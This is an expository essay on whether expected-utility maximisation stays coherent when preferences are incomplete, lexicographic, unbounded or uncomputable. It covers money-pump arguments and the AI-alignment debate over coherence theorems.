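# Whether expected-utility maximisation is coherent when the utility function is arbitrary or path-dependent

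## Expected utility and the ways it could fail to be coherent

Expected-utility theory is the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. Under this theory, an agent should score each possible result of an option by how much the agent values it, weight each score by the result's probability, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. The theory does not specify what the agent should value.

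Early versions of expected-utility theory specified the utility function. In 1654 Blaise Pascal, writing to Pierre Fermat about how gamblers should divide the stakes of an unfinished game, valued a gamble at its average money payoff. As Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*, the St Petersburg game posed a problem for this rule. The game pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 50 cents to the average, so anyone following Pascal's rule should pay any finite price to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings, its "utility", which grows more slowly than the money does. Bernoulli took utility to be the logarithm of a person's total wealth, which makes the game worth just $2 to someone who owns nothing else. But people differ in what they get out of money, and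 they care about other things too. Under the modern rule, each agent should therefore maximise the expectation of their own utility function, whatever it is.

An *outcome* is whatever the agent ends up with, described in as much detail as the decision problem specifies. A *prospect*, or lottery, is a probability distribution over outcomes. A *utility function* u assigns a real number to each outcome. If a prospect L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

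EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares a sure £100 with a ticket that pays £1000 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The ticket pays £200 on average. But if the agent's utilities for £0, £100 and £1000 are 0, 1 and 4, the ticket's expected utility is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent should take the £100. If the utility of £1000 is 6 instead, the ticket's expected utility is 1.2 and the agent should take the ticket. Both sets of utilities rank more money above less, so the right choice depends on the distances between the utilities, and something has to determine those distances.

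### The axioms and the theorem

Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that anything could determine the spacing between an agent's utilities. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals an order of preference, but infinitely many spacings fit that order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed that choices between gambles could reveal the spacing. For example, an agent might value £100 for sure exactly as much as a one-in-four chance of £1000 and otherwise nothing. If £0 and £100 have utilities 0 and 1, then £1000 must have utility 4, because 1/4 × 4 = 1. If the chance were one in six instead, £1000 would have utility 6.

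This procedure assumes that the agent already ranks gambles by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. Here A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them. The lottery [p: A, 1−p: C] gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

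| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Preferences line up in an order. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone. | For any C and any p > 0: A ≽ B if and only if [p: A, 1−p: C] ≽ [p: B, 1−p: C] |
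| Continuity | Some gamble between a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good as one in between. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p: [p: A, 1−p: C] ∼ B |

An agent must also treat a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Some authors list this requirement as a fifth axiom.

All of these axioms have critics. Continuity, for instance, seems to imply that a small enough risk of death is worth running for $10, which many people deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

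Given finitely many outcomes, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Decision theorists call a result of this kind a *representation theorem*. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The function is therefore unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. In the ticket example, doubling the utilities and adding 10 turns 0, 1 and 4 into 10, 12 and 18. The ticket's expected utility is then 11.6, which is still less than the alternative's 12. So no outcome has a utility of 5 in any absolute sense, and comparing one person's utilities with another's requires further assumptions.

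The theorem does not show why anyone should satisfy the axioms, and it does not restrict which utility function results. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, leaves the choice of utility function just as open.

### Two readings of the utility function

Even if a utility function fits an agent's preferences, we can still ask what its numbers represent. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, contrast two answers. Behaviourists take utilities to be convenient redescriptions of patterns in people's behaviour. Mentalists take them to represent mental states that are as real as electrons, though nobody observes them directly. A *constructivist* can hold a position in between, accepting that preferences are mental judgements but treating utility as defined by those preferences, with no independent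 standing.

Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes constructivism from realism about probabilities by the direction of explanation, and the same distinction applies to utilities. Constructivists hold that the preferences explain why the numbers are what they are, while realists hold that what the numbers stand for helps to explain the preferences. Elliott also shows that the same preferences fit more than one set of numbers if the form of the theory is allowed to vary. For example, if we move some probability from rain to dry weather and rescale the utilities of the outcomes in each to compensate, every preference stays the same. A constructivist will call the two sets of numbers different notations for the same facts, but a realist has to say whether they describe two different minds.

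The debate between mentalists and behaviourists is unsettled. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that philosophers typically favour the mentalist reading and economists the behaviourist one. He argues that mentalism is better for describing people, but that advice about how to choose requires the behaviourist reading. Dietrich and List defend mentalism for economics as a descriptive science. They argue that even if choices were the only evidence, a theory could still be about more than its evidence, much as archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived. A familiar objection to equating preference with choice, set out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, is that it leaves nothing that could explain the choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues against the majority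 of philosophers that even theorists who want everyday psychological explanations should read preferences behaviourally.

The dispute over what preference means affects whether the completeness axiom holds. If preferring A to B just means choosing A over B, completeness holds automatically, since the agent must end up choosing something. But if preference is a judgement, completeness can fail because the agent may not have made a judgement about A and B.

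It also changes what "maximise expected utility" means. On Buchak's narrow version, an agent must maximise the expectation of the agent's own utility function. The wide version requires only that there be some utility function whose expectation the agent maximises. Satisfying the axioms is equivalent only to meeting the wide version. A mentalist should find this unsettling, because an agent could behave as if maximising a function that is not the agent's own. This cannot happen if utility is defined from preference, but von Neumann's procedure can still fail to yield a utility function. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an agent who ranks c between a and b yet prefers c to every lottery between a and b.

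### The money pump

Since the theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms, their defenders need a separate argument, and the most familiar one concerns transitivity. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). An associate professorship would pay $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship $6,000 (contract C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each higher title means only slightly lower pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. The academic bribes the dean with $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic then has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

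No utility function fits a cycle like this, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). A *money pump* is a series of trades, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent certainly worse off by those same preferences. It is meant to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* traces the idea to Ramsey and notes that it assumes that money can be combined with the goods in question and that each swap is worth some positive sum to the agent, however much the agent has already paid.

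In this simple form, the pump works only on someone who never looks ahead. An academic who knows the dean's whole plan can reason backwards from the last trade. Holding B, the academic would pay to get A back, so accepting the second trade means ending up with A and $60 less, which is worse than having C and $20 less. The academic therefore makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C, which is not a sure loss.

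Gustafsson repairs the argument by having the dean ask for money only in the first offer. The dean first offers to close the file for $20, leaving the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if the academic refuses that too, C in exchange for A. Working backwards again, the academic would take C at the last step, and so would accept B at the middle step because they prefer it to C. The first choice is therefore between A less $20 and B. As long as the preference for A over B is worth more than $20, the academic pays, even though refusing every offer would have left them with A for free.

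The problem is that the academic follows a *dominated* strategy, a plan certain to turn out worse than another that was available all along. The loss need not be in money. The argument also requires the preferences to stay the same from the first offer to the last. If the academic lost interest in titles halfway through, the loss would not show that the academic's preferences at any one moment were inconsistent.

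### What "coherent" and "arbitrary" can mean

The question whether maximising expected utility is coherent can be about at least four different things.

Expected-utility maximisation can fail to be coherent because there is no well-defined quantity to maximise, as in the academic's case. Even an agent with a well-defined utility function may have this problem if utilities can grow without limit. A St Petersburg game with prizes in utility has infinite expected utility, and so does the same game with every prize improved, so comparing their expected utilities does not rank one above the other.

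Coherence may also mean that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. Buchak compares this with logical consistency among beliefs, because one can check how the preferences fit together without asking whether any of them is sensible.

*There are no coherence theorems* argues that avoiding sure loss is a separate matter from satisfying the expected-utility axioms. Representation theorems don't mention dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, from sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Showing that agents who violate the axioms are open to sure loss requires a money pump for each axiom. Gustafsson claims compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Critics object most strongly to the pump for completeness. They defend agents with preferential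 gaps, who have no preference between two options even after a small improvement to one of them.

Expected-utility theory rules out some patterns of choice when outcomes are described as sums of money. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices of the following kind, given here with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures. The first is between a sure $2400 and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2500, a 66% chance of $2400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of $2400 and a 33% chance of $2500. Many people take the sure $2400 in the first case and the chance of $2500 in the second. If u($0) is set at 0, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function over sums of money can produce both. But the contradiction goes away if "nothing, after turning down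 a sure $2400" may count as a different outcome from plain "nothing". With enough freedom to distinguish outcomes in this way, every contradiction would go away, and the norm of maximising expected utility would, in Buchak's phrase, "lose its bite".

"Arbitrary" is ambiguous too. A utility function can be arbitrary in its content, since the theory accepts any ends at all, in the spirit of David Hume, who held that no desire is contrary to reason. The theory still constrains how people pursue those ends. If a collector cares only about owning left shoes and values each one equally, he must prefer an even chance of ten left shoes to a guaranteed four. A function can also be arbitrary in the sense that someone makes it up afterwards to fit the behaviour. If we watch a man for a day, then assign utility 1 to doing exactly what he did and 0 to everything else, he counts as a perfect maximiser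 whatever he did. Unless something limits which functions are allowed, writing the function after the fact leaves the theory with no demands to make on choice.

The case against expected-utility maximisation consists of three objections. The first is that an agent may have no function it can maximise, because no function fits its preferences or because nobody can compute the one that does. The second is that any function may be allowed, in which case whatever an agent does counts as maximising something and the theory rules out no behaviour. The third is that the function may be neither stable nor grounded, because experience changes it or because the agent has to choose it, and the theory then seems to give the agent no basis for choosing.

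## Preferences that no utility function represents

A utility function gives every option a finite real number and so ranks every pair of options, which means it can't represent every agent's preferences. Some preferences leave pairs of options unranked. Others rank every pair but have too many steps for the real numbers to match. Some prospects would also need a utility that is infinite or that depends on the order in which we add up the terms.

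### Gaps between options

Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will have no preference, but will prefer one pot if we add an eleventh bill to it. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The person may again have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not create one. Any improvement to one option ends indifference, whereas a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the album, persists after at least some small improvements.

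Indifference between A and B means that both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold, and a gap means that neither does. No utility function can represent a gap. If the egg or the album had the higher utility, the person would prefer it, so the two utilities would have to be equal. But the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so the egg plus a dollar would have a higher utility than the album, even though the person does not prefer it to the album.

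Treating the person as indifferent each time preserves completeness but violates transitivity, because the person would be indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, while preferring the egg plus a dollar to the egg. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) examine the exact conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness. They suggest that the arguments may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete.

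The economist Robert Aumann considered completeness perhaps "the most questionable" of the axioms, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) notes, and in 1962 he developed a utility theory without it. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes one of his examples. A person prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. As the probability of coffee falls, there need not be an exact point of indifference. There may instead be a range of probabilities in which the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

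A record of choices alone can hide gaps in people's preferences, because people may have to choose between options they cannot compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data developers use to align AI systems with human values for this reason. The people who supply the data must always pick one alternative and cannot call two incomparable.

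Aumann showed that if an agent with gaps in its preferences satisfies independence and a form of continuity, there is a utility function that gives higher expected utility to one prospect than another whenever the agent prefers it. But the function also ranks pairs the agent does not rank. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this by using a set of functions. The agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B.

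For example, suppose one function assigns 10 to the egg and 8 to the album, another assigns 8 to the egg and 10 to the album, and both value a dollar at 0.1. Both functions rank the egg plus a dollar above the egg alone, but they disagree about whether it is better than the album. They would agree only if the added money exceeded $20. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, extended this approach to agents whose probabilities are also imprecise. Removing completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves a convex set of expected utilities, meaning any weighted average of two members is also a member.

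A set of functions settles what the agent prefers, but not always what it may choose. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, describes a rule on which an agent may choose anything to which it prefers no available alternative. He treats this as the same as choosing something that is best by at least one function. With three options the two can differ. Suppose two functions value A at 4 and 4, B at 10 and 0, and C at 0 and 10. Neither B nor C beats A by both functions, yet A is not best by either of them. (A coin toss between B and C, worth 5 by both, would beat A if it were available.)

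In 2010, Caspar Hare described another difficulty, which arises under uncertainty. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Every function in the set ranks the left-hand box higher, by exactly the value of a dollar. But the agent also knows that if it saw inside the boxes, it would have no preference between them, however the coin landed. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman presents a new puzzle about incomplete preferences under uncertainty, develops a different theory of choice in response, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness.

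### When one good always comes first

An agent can have complete and transitive preferences that no utility function represents. Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. Each option is a pair (x, y), where x and y can be any real numbers from 0 to 1. The agent always prefers more x, and prefers more y only when the x values are equal. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words in the same way, by second letter only when the first letters match.

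Suppose a function u represented these preferences. For each value of x, the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0) and there is a gap between them on the number line. Gaps for different values of x cannot overlap. If x′ is greater than x, the agent prefers even (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so the whole gap for x′ lies above the gap for x. Every gap contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so picking one from each gap gives a different rational number for every real number between 0 and 1. This is impossible because the rational numbers are countable, meaning we can list them as first, second, third and so on, while Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable. Therefore u cannot exist.

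The proof depends on the options forming a continuum. If x and y were whole numbers from 0 to 100, then 1000x + y would represent the same ranking. Nobody can tell apart uncountably many amounts of anything, so we might dismiss Debreu's example as a mathematical curiosity.

But once we bring in probabilities, three outcomes are enough to produce preferences that no utility function represents. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses the case of a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the second bar. These preferences violate continuity. If death has a utility of 0 and one bar has a utility of 1, two bars must have a utility above 1, say 1.01. A gamble with a 0.5% risk of death and otherwise two bars then has an expected utility of 0.995 × 1.01, or about 1.005, so the person should take it. Making the second bar worth less lowers the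 risk the person should accept, but never to zero.

We can still represent them by replacing the single number with a vector, or list of numbers. The first component is minus the probability of death, and the second is the expected number of bars. One bar for certain has the vector (0, 1), and the gamble has (−0.005, 1.99). The person compares the first components and, because they differ, ignores the second. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that vectors compared in this way can represent agents who satisfy the other axioms but not continuity. If an agent instead requires one vector to be at least as high in every component, the agent's preferences have gaps rather than being lexicographic. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives up completeness in this way when utilities compete.

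### Infinite and undefined expectations

A utility function can also assign a value to every outcome but no finite expected utility to some prospects. In a St Petersburg game with prizes measured in utility, each possible prize adds the same amount to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

Allowing infinity as a utility does not solve the problem. A one-in-a-million chance of playing the game also has infinite expected utility, so the theory could not rank playing for certain above it. Every prize in the game is finite, so whatever the agent won, it would give back the winnings and pay a fee to play again.

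The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004, has no expectation at all. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, the agent gains 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. After we multiply by the probabilities, the contributions are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But if we take one gain and then two losses each time,

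1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

the same contributions approach half that amount. Bernhard Riemann showed in the nineteenth century how to rearrange a series of this kind to reach any total whatever. The rules of the game fix the prizes and their probabilities but give no order for adding them up, so no total has a better claim than the others to be the game's expected utility. Nover and Hájek also considered a version in which every payoff is slightly higher. It is plainly the better game, but comparing expectations cannot explain why, because neither game has one.

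The usual remedy is to bound the utility function. If every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, so does every prospect, and the order of addition makes no difference. Peter Fishburn showed that Savage's axioms already imply a bound. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't when each prospect has only finitely many possible outcomes, and Gustafsson defends them only for such prospects.

Not everyone will accept the consequences of bounding utility. If utility is capped at 1, a good life has a utility of 0.99 and death has a utility of 0, the agent will refuse a 2% risk of death for any prize, even a million more years of the same life. The bound also limits what agents may value, which expected-utility theory was supposed to leave up to them.

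### Must an agent without a utility function lose?

Writers on AI have often held that an agent with no utility function is bound to waste something it values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) attributes this result to a large family of "coherence theorems". In one of its examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No single exchange rate would justify all three trades.

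Thornley replies that no theorem establishes the general claim. The closest is the complete class theorem, under which a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Stephen Omohundro also assumed completeness in an early argument from 2007, where he treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked all options.

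Some readers of Thornley's essay objected to his definition of a coherence theorem. They apply the term to any proof that an agent who follows certain principles has a certain property, which clearly includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Thornley accepts that people can use the term this way. His point still holds, because such a theorem does not show that agents without a utility function lose anything.

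The case against gaps therefore depends on a money pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The arguments for the other axioms also depend on it, because Gustafsson's pumps for those axioms assume completeness. The agent starts with the egg (A). A trader offers the album (B) in exchange, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between them. The trader then offers the egg less a dollar (A−) for B. The agent has no preference between these either, so it may accept again. It now has A− when it could have kept A.

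Unlike the academic, an agent facing this pump can refuse either trade without going against its preferences. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding the agent to choose anything it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A will keep B when the trader offers A−.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences later on. Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between B and C. Because it looks ahead, it does this only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. The rule could go against the agent's preferences only by excluding B for being worse than A and leaving the agent with C, where C is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, and the agent would not have given up A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive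 and that it knows which offers are coming. If it doesn't know, we can blame a loss on its ignorance instead of its preferences.

Gustafsson argues that options the agent has already turned down should not affect what it chooses now. The agent has no preference between A− and B, so choosing A− after giving up A cannot be irrational. But ending up with A− after giving up A is irrational, and he holds that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must be the first trade. A rational agent with gaps in its preferences would refuse that trade as a precaution, even if it felt certain that it would choose B later.

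The precaution protects the agent against Chang's non-forcing pump but lets Gustafsson build a forcing one. The agent starts with the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent gets by accepting | What a cautious agent does, reasoning backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, less $1 | Accepts, since refusing could lead to the egg less $2 and to nothing it prefers |
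| 2 | The egg, less $2 | May accept or refuse |
| 3 | The album | Accepts, since refusing could lead to the album less $1 and to nothing it prefers |
| 4 | The album, less $1 | May accept or refuse |

The agent pays $1 at the first offer, although refusing all four would have left it with the egg for free. An agent that follows Thornley's rule can safely refuse them all, because after turning down the egg less $1 it will not accept the egg less $2, and after turning down the album it will not accept the album less $1.

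Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to stick to such a plan at the fourth offer, because it ruled out the album less $1 only because the full album was available, and now it isn't. This shows that abandoning the plan would not be irrational, but not that keeping to it would be. The agent has no preference either way, and if it knows it will keep to the plan, it doesn't need the precaution. Thornley adds that predictions about AI systems depend on what those systems will do, and a system that follows his rule will let past options influence its choices whether or not rationality requires it to.

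Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, takes preferences to be dispositions to choose. He suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model an AI system's behaviour. He understands Thornley to be asking whether the system will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales says he cannot do justice to the issue, and he offers no detailed argument.

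### What agents with gaps could gain by closing them

An agent that never suffers a sure loss might still do better with complete preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with an example in which John and David must share a pizza. They have three chances to swap it for one with a randomly chosen topping, and each can veto any swap.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
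|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
| David | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of those two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could sign a randomised contract under which John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as they would without the contract, but get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both of them like.

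Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with gaps like these has an incentive to commit to a fuller ranking until a utility function fits its preferences. They also list weak points in the argument. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they trade. John and David must also agree about which offers are likely, and bargaining over the contract could break down.

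In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen disputes this conclusion. His agents compare whole plans and choose an acceptable one, excluding any that they earlier considered worse than another acceptable plan. He proves that such agents can avoid sure losses without passing up sure gains, even when chance affects the results. In place of transitivity, he assumes the weaker condition that no cycle of weak preferences includes a strict one. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, considers this condition sufficient for rational preference. Petersen's results suggest that John and David's trouble comes from refusing every swap that is not an immediate improvement, rather than from the preference gaps.

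An agent that follows a rule like Petersen's might gradually develop complete preferences. Petersen answers this objection with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but this does not mean that it preferred hay. He also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of. In that case the rule can close some gaps in their preferences, but the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how many. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the agent then closes the gaps at the start, when it picks a plan.

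This reply has some mathematical support. If an agent has finitely many utility functions and can randomise over its plans, then any plan that no other plan beats on every function maximises some weighted average of them. Someone who watches the agent carry out the plan can therefore describe it as maximising that average, which fits Bales's suspicion about behaviour. But the agent could have picked a plan that maximises a different average without any change in its preferences, so the weights describe only the plan it chose, and its preferences still have gaps.

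### The penny and the vanishing risk

The candy-bar case shows why continuity is harder to defend than the other axioms. Suppose the person would give up a penny to have two bars instead of one. They also prefer one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. By transitivity, they prefer two bars less a penny to every such gamble, so they will pay a penny to remove any risk of death, however small.

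Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation" because the payment stays fixed while the benefit shrinks towards nothing. The person still gets a real reduction in a risk that matters more to them than any number of pennies, so this is not a sure loss. Bales doubts that advanced AI systems would necessarily avoid paying on such terms, which is a separate question from whether calling them expected-utility maximisers would tell us much.

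Gustafsson needs an extra principle to count the payment as irrational, one against paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. He allows that this principle may be less plausible than the one against sure loss. He also describes a ranking that compares prospects by their chances of the worst outcome, then of the next worst, and so on. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and no money pump can force a sure loss on an agent who uses it. Avoiding sure loss therefore cannot be the reason to accept continuity.

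Gustafsson also objects that an agent who cares infinitely more about one outcome than another should pay any finite amount for the slightest improvement in its chances, which seems fanatical. But he concedes that an infinite difference in preference might justify such behaviour. His argument will therefore mainly persuade people who already reject infinite differences, most of whom hardly need an argument for continuity.

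### Whether Humean preferences fit the axioms

Humeans define rational choice as maximising expected utility, where the utility function measures the agent's own preferences, whatever they are. Wedgwood doubts that such preferences need to satisfy the axioms. He argues that in ordinary English, to prefer something is either to like it more or to choose it. Some decision theorists instead use the word for a judgement that one thing is better than another.

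A person's likings can conflict without being irrational. Someone may want to read John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover because it is illuminating, but be put off because it is long and wordy. Such mixed feelings do not produce a consistent ranking.

Choices can depend on what else is available. Someone who cannot rank a career in the army against one in the church may find both acceptable. If the army then offers a second post that is identical but pays $500 more, the original post is no longer acceptable, but the church still is. In Wedgwood's view, the person now prefers the church to the original post, which no fixed set of utilities can represent. A Humean can answer that the better-paid post is what rules out the original one, and that a preference between two options is what the agent would choose if there were no others. The case then involves only an ordinary gap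 in the person's preferences, which a set of utility functions can represent.

If preferences are judgements about what is better, they can conflict with sensible choice. An agent might be 51% confident that A is slightly better than B and 49% confident that B is vastly better than A. It believes that A is probably better, but it should choose B. Ranking options by their expected goodness avoids this conflict. Such rankings satisfy the coherence axioms, but they depend entirely on the agent's beliefs about what is good, which makes utility redundant as a measure of preference. Wedgwood concludes that rational choices maximise a kind of expected goodness rather than expected utility.

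This conclusion depends on his list being exhaustive. Daniel Hausman takes preferences to be "total subjective comparative evaluations", which weigh everything the agent considers relevant. Wedgwood replies that Hausman never explains how these differ from judgements about value. A Humean has to show that someone can weigh everything and favour one option without believing it is better.

Wedgwood also argues that completeness demands too much of a finite mind. The representation theorems require an agent to rank infinitely many lotteries, and nobody can hold infinitely many preferences. James Joyce and others therefore require only that an agent's actual preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent set. There may be many such extensions, each with its own utility function, so the agent may again have to be represented by a set of functions. Gustafsson answers that a preference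 is a disposition to rank two options when comparing them. A finite mind can have infinitely many such dispositions, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Wedgwood rejects this reading because he thinks the demands of rationality are weaker for mere dispositions than for actual attitudes. Gustafsson's answer also assumes that the agent has a procedure for ranking any pair of options, and for some utility functions no such procedure exists.

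## Utility functions that cannot be computed

A representation theorem proves that a utility function exists without giving a way to calculate its values. A function is *computable* if some program can take any input and return the right answer after finitely many steps. When the answers are real numbers, whose decimals may go on forever, the program only has to approximate them to any requested precision. Many well-defined functions are not computable. For example, Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no program can compute the function that assigns 1 to every program that eventually halts and 0 to every program that runs forever.

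An agent with a utility function of this kind could satisfy every axiom and still have no general method for finding out which of two options it prefers. In an exchange about the online essay *Against utility functions*, its author complained that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem hides assumptions that real agents constantly violate, such as that an agent can compute utilities in time to make decisions. A commenter replied that neither the theorem nor the concept of a utility function assumes this, and that the assumption applies only to agents designed to score possible actions against an explicit copy of their utility function. The commenter is right about the theorem, whose axioms mention only preferences. But agents need a utility function they can use if expected-utility theory is supposed to advise them on how to choose.

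### Reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a set of assumptions he calls *reductive utility*. Under these assumptions, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, given, for example, by the position and momentum of every particle. Utility is a computable function from these worlds to real numbers.

The view Demski criticises is appealing because the physical facts seem to settle everything else, and if a part of the brain evaluates outcomes, it presumably does so by computation. Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man. He later explained that he had made the view more extreme than necessary to make several separate points at once. Someone could therefore reject one part of the view and keep the others.

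Demski disputes the claim that worlds are physical configurations, arguing that a theory of rational agents should start from what an agent can think about. An agent infers both chairs and quarks from its experience, and it can have beliefs about chairs without knowing any physics. It also couldn't work with complete descriptions of worlds even if it had them. Bradley points out in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction* (2014) that no real agent could list every feature of the possible outcomes and states of the world.

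Making utility a function of such worlds creates further difficulties. If worlds are arrangements of quarks, the utility function of a person who cares about beauty and consciousness has to include a way of detecting them in those arrangements. On this view, there is also no uncertainty about value once the physical facts are settled, so someone who knew where every particle was could not still wonder how much a fish's pain matters.

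Demski objects to the demand for computability because it excludes some preferences that look perfectly reasonable.

### Why a computable function must be continuous

His example comes from the procrastination paradox. An agent can press a button on any day. It gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses the button, however long it waits, and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. A program could read along the string until it found a 1 and then print 10. But if the string contained only 0s, the program would never stop.

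No program can compute this utility function, even to within 1. Suppose one could. Given the history in which the agent never presses the button, it would print a number between −11 and −9 and halt after reading, say, the first 500 days. Given a history in which the agent first presses the button on day 501, it would read the same 500 zeros and print the same number, but the correct utility is 10.

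The same argument applies to any utility function over endless histories. A program that halts has read only finitely much of the history, so it gives the same answer for every history that begins in the same way. If that answer is always accurate to within 1, the utilities of those histories can differ by at most 2, and a stricter standard of accuracy forces them closer together. A computable function must therefore be *continuous*, in the sense that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. (This has nothing to do with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which concerns probabilities.)

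*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) defines a utility function as computable when a program can calculate lower and upper bounds on the utility from the history so far, and these bounds converge to the true value as the history grows. While nobody presses the button, the lower bound can never rise above −10 and the upper bound can never fall below 10.

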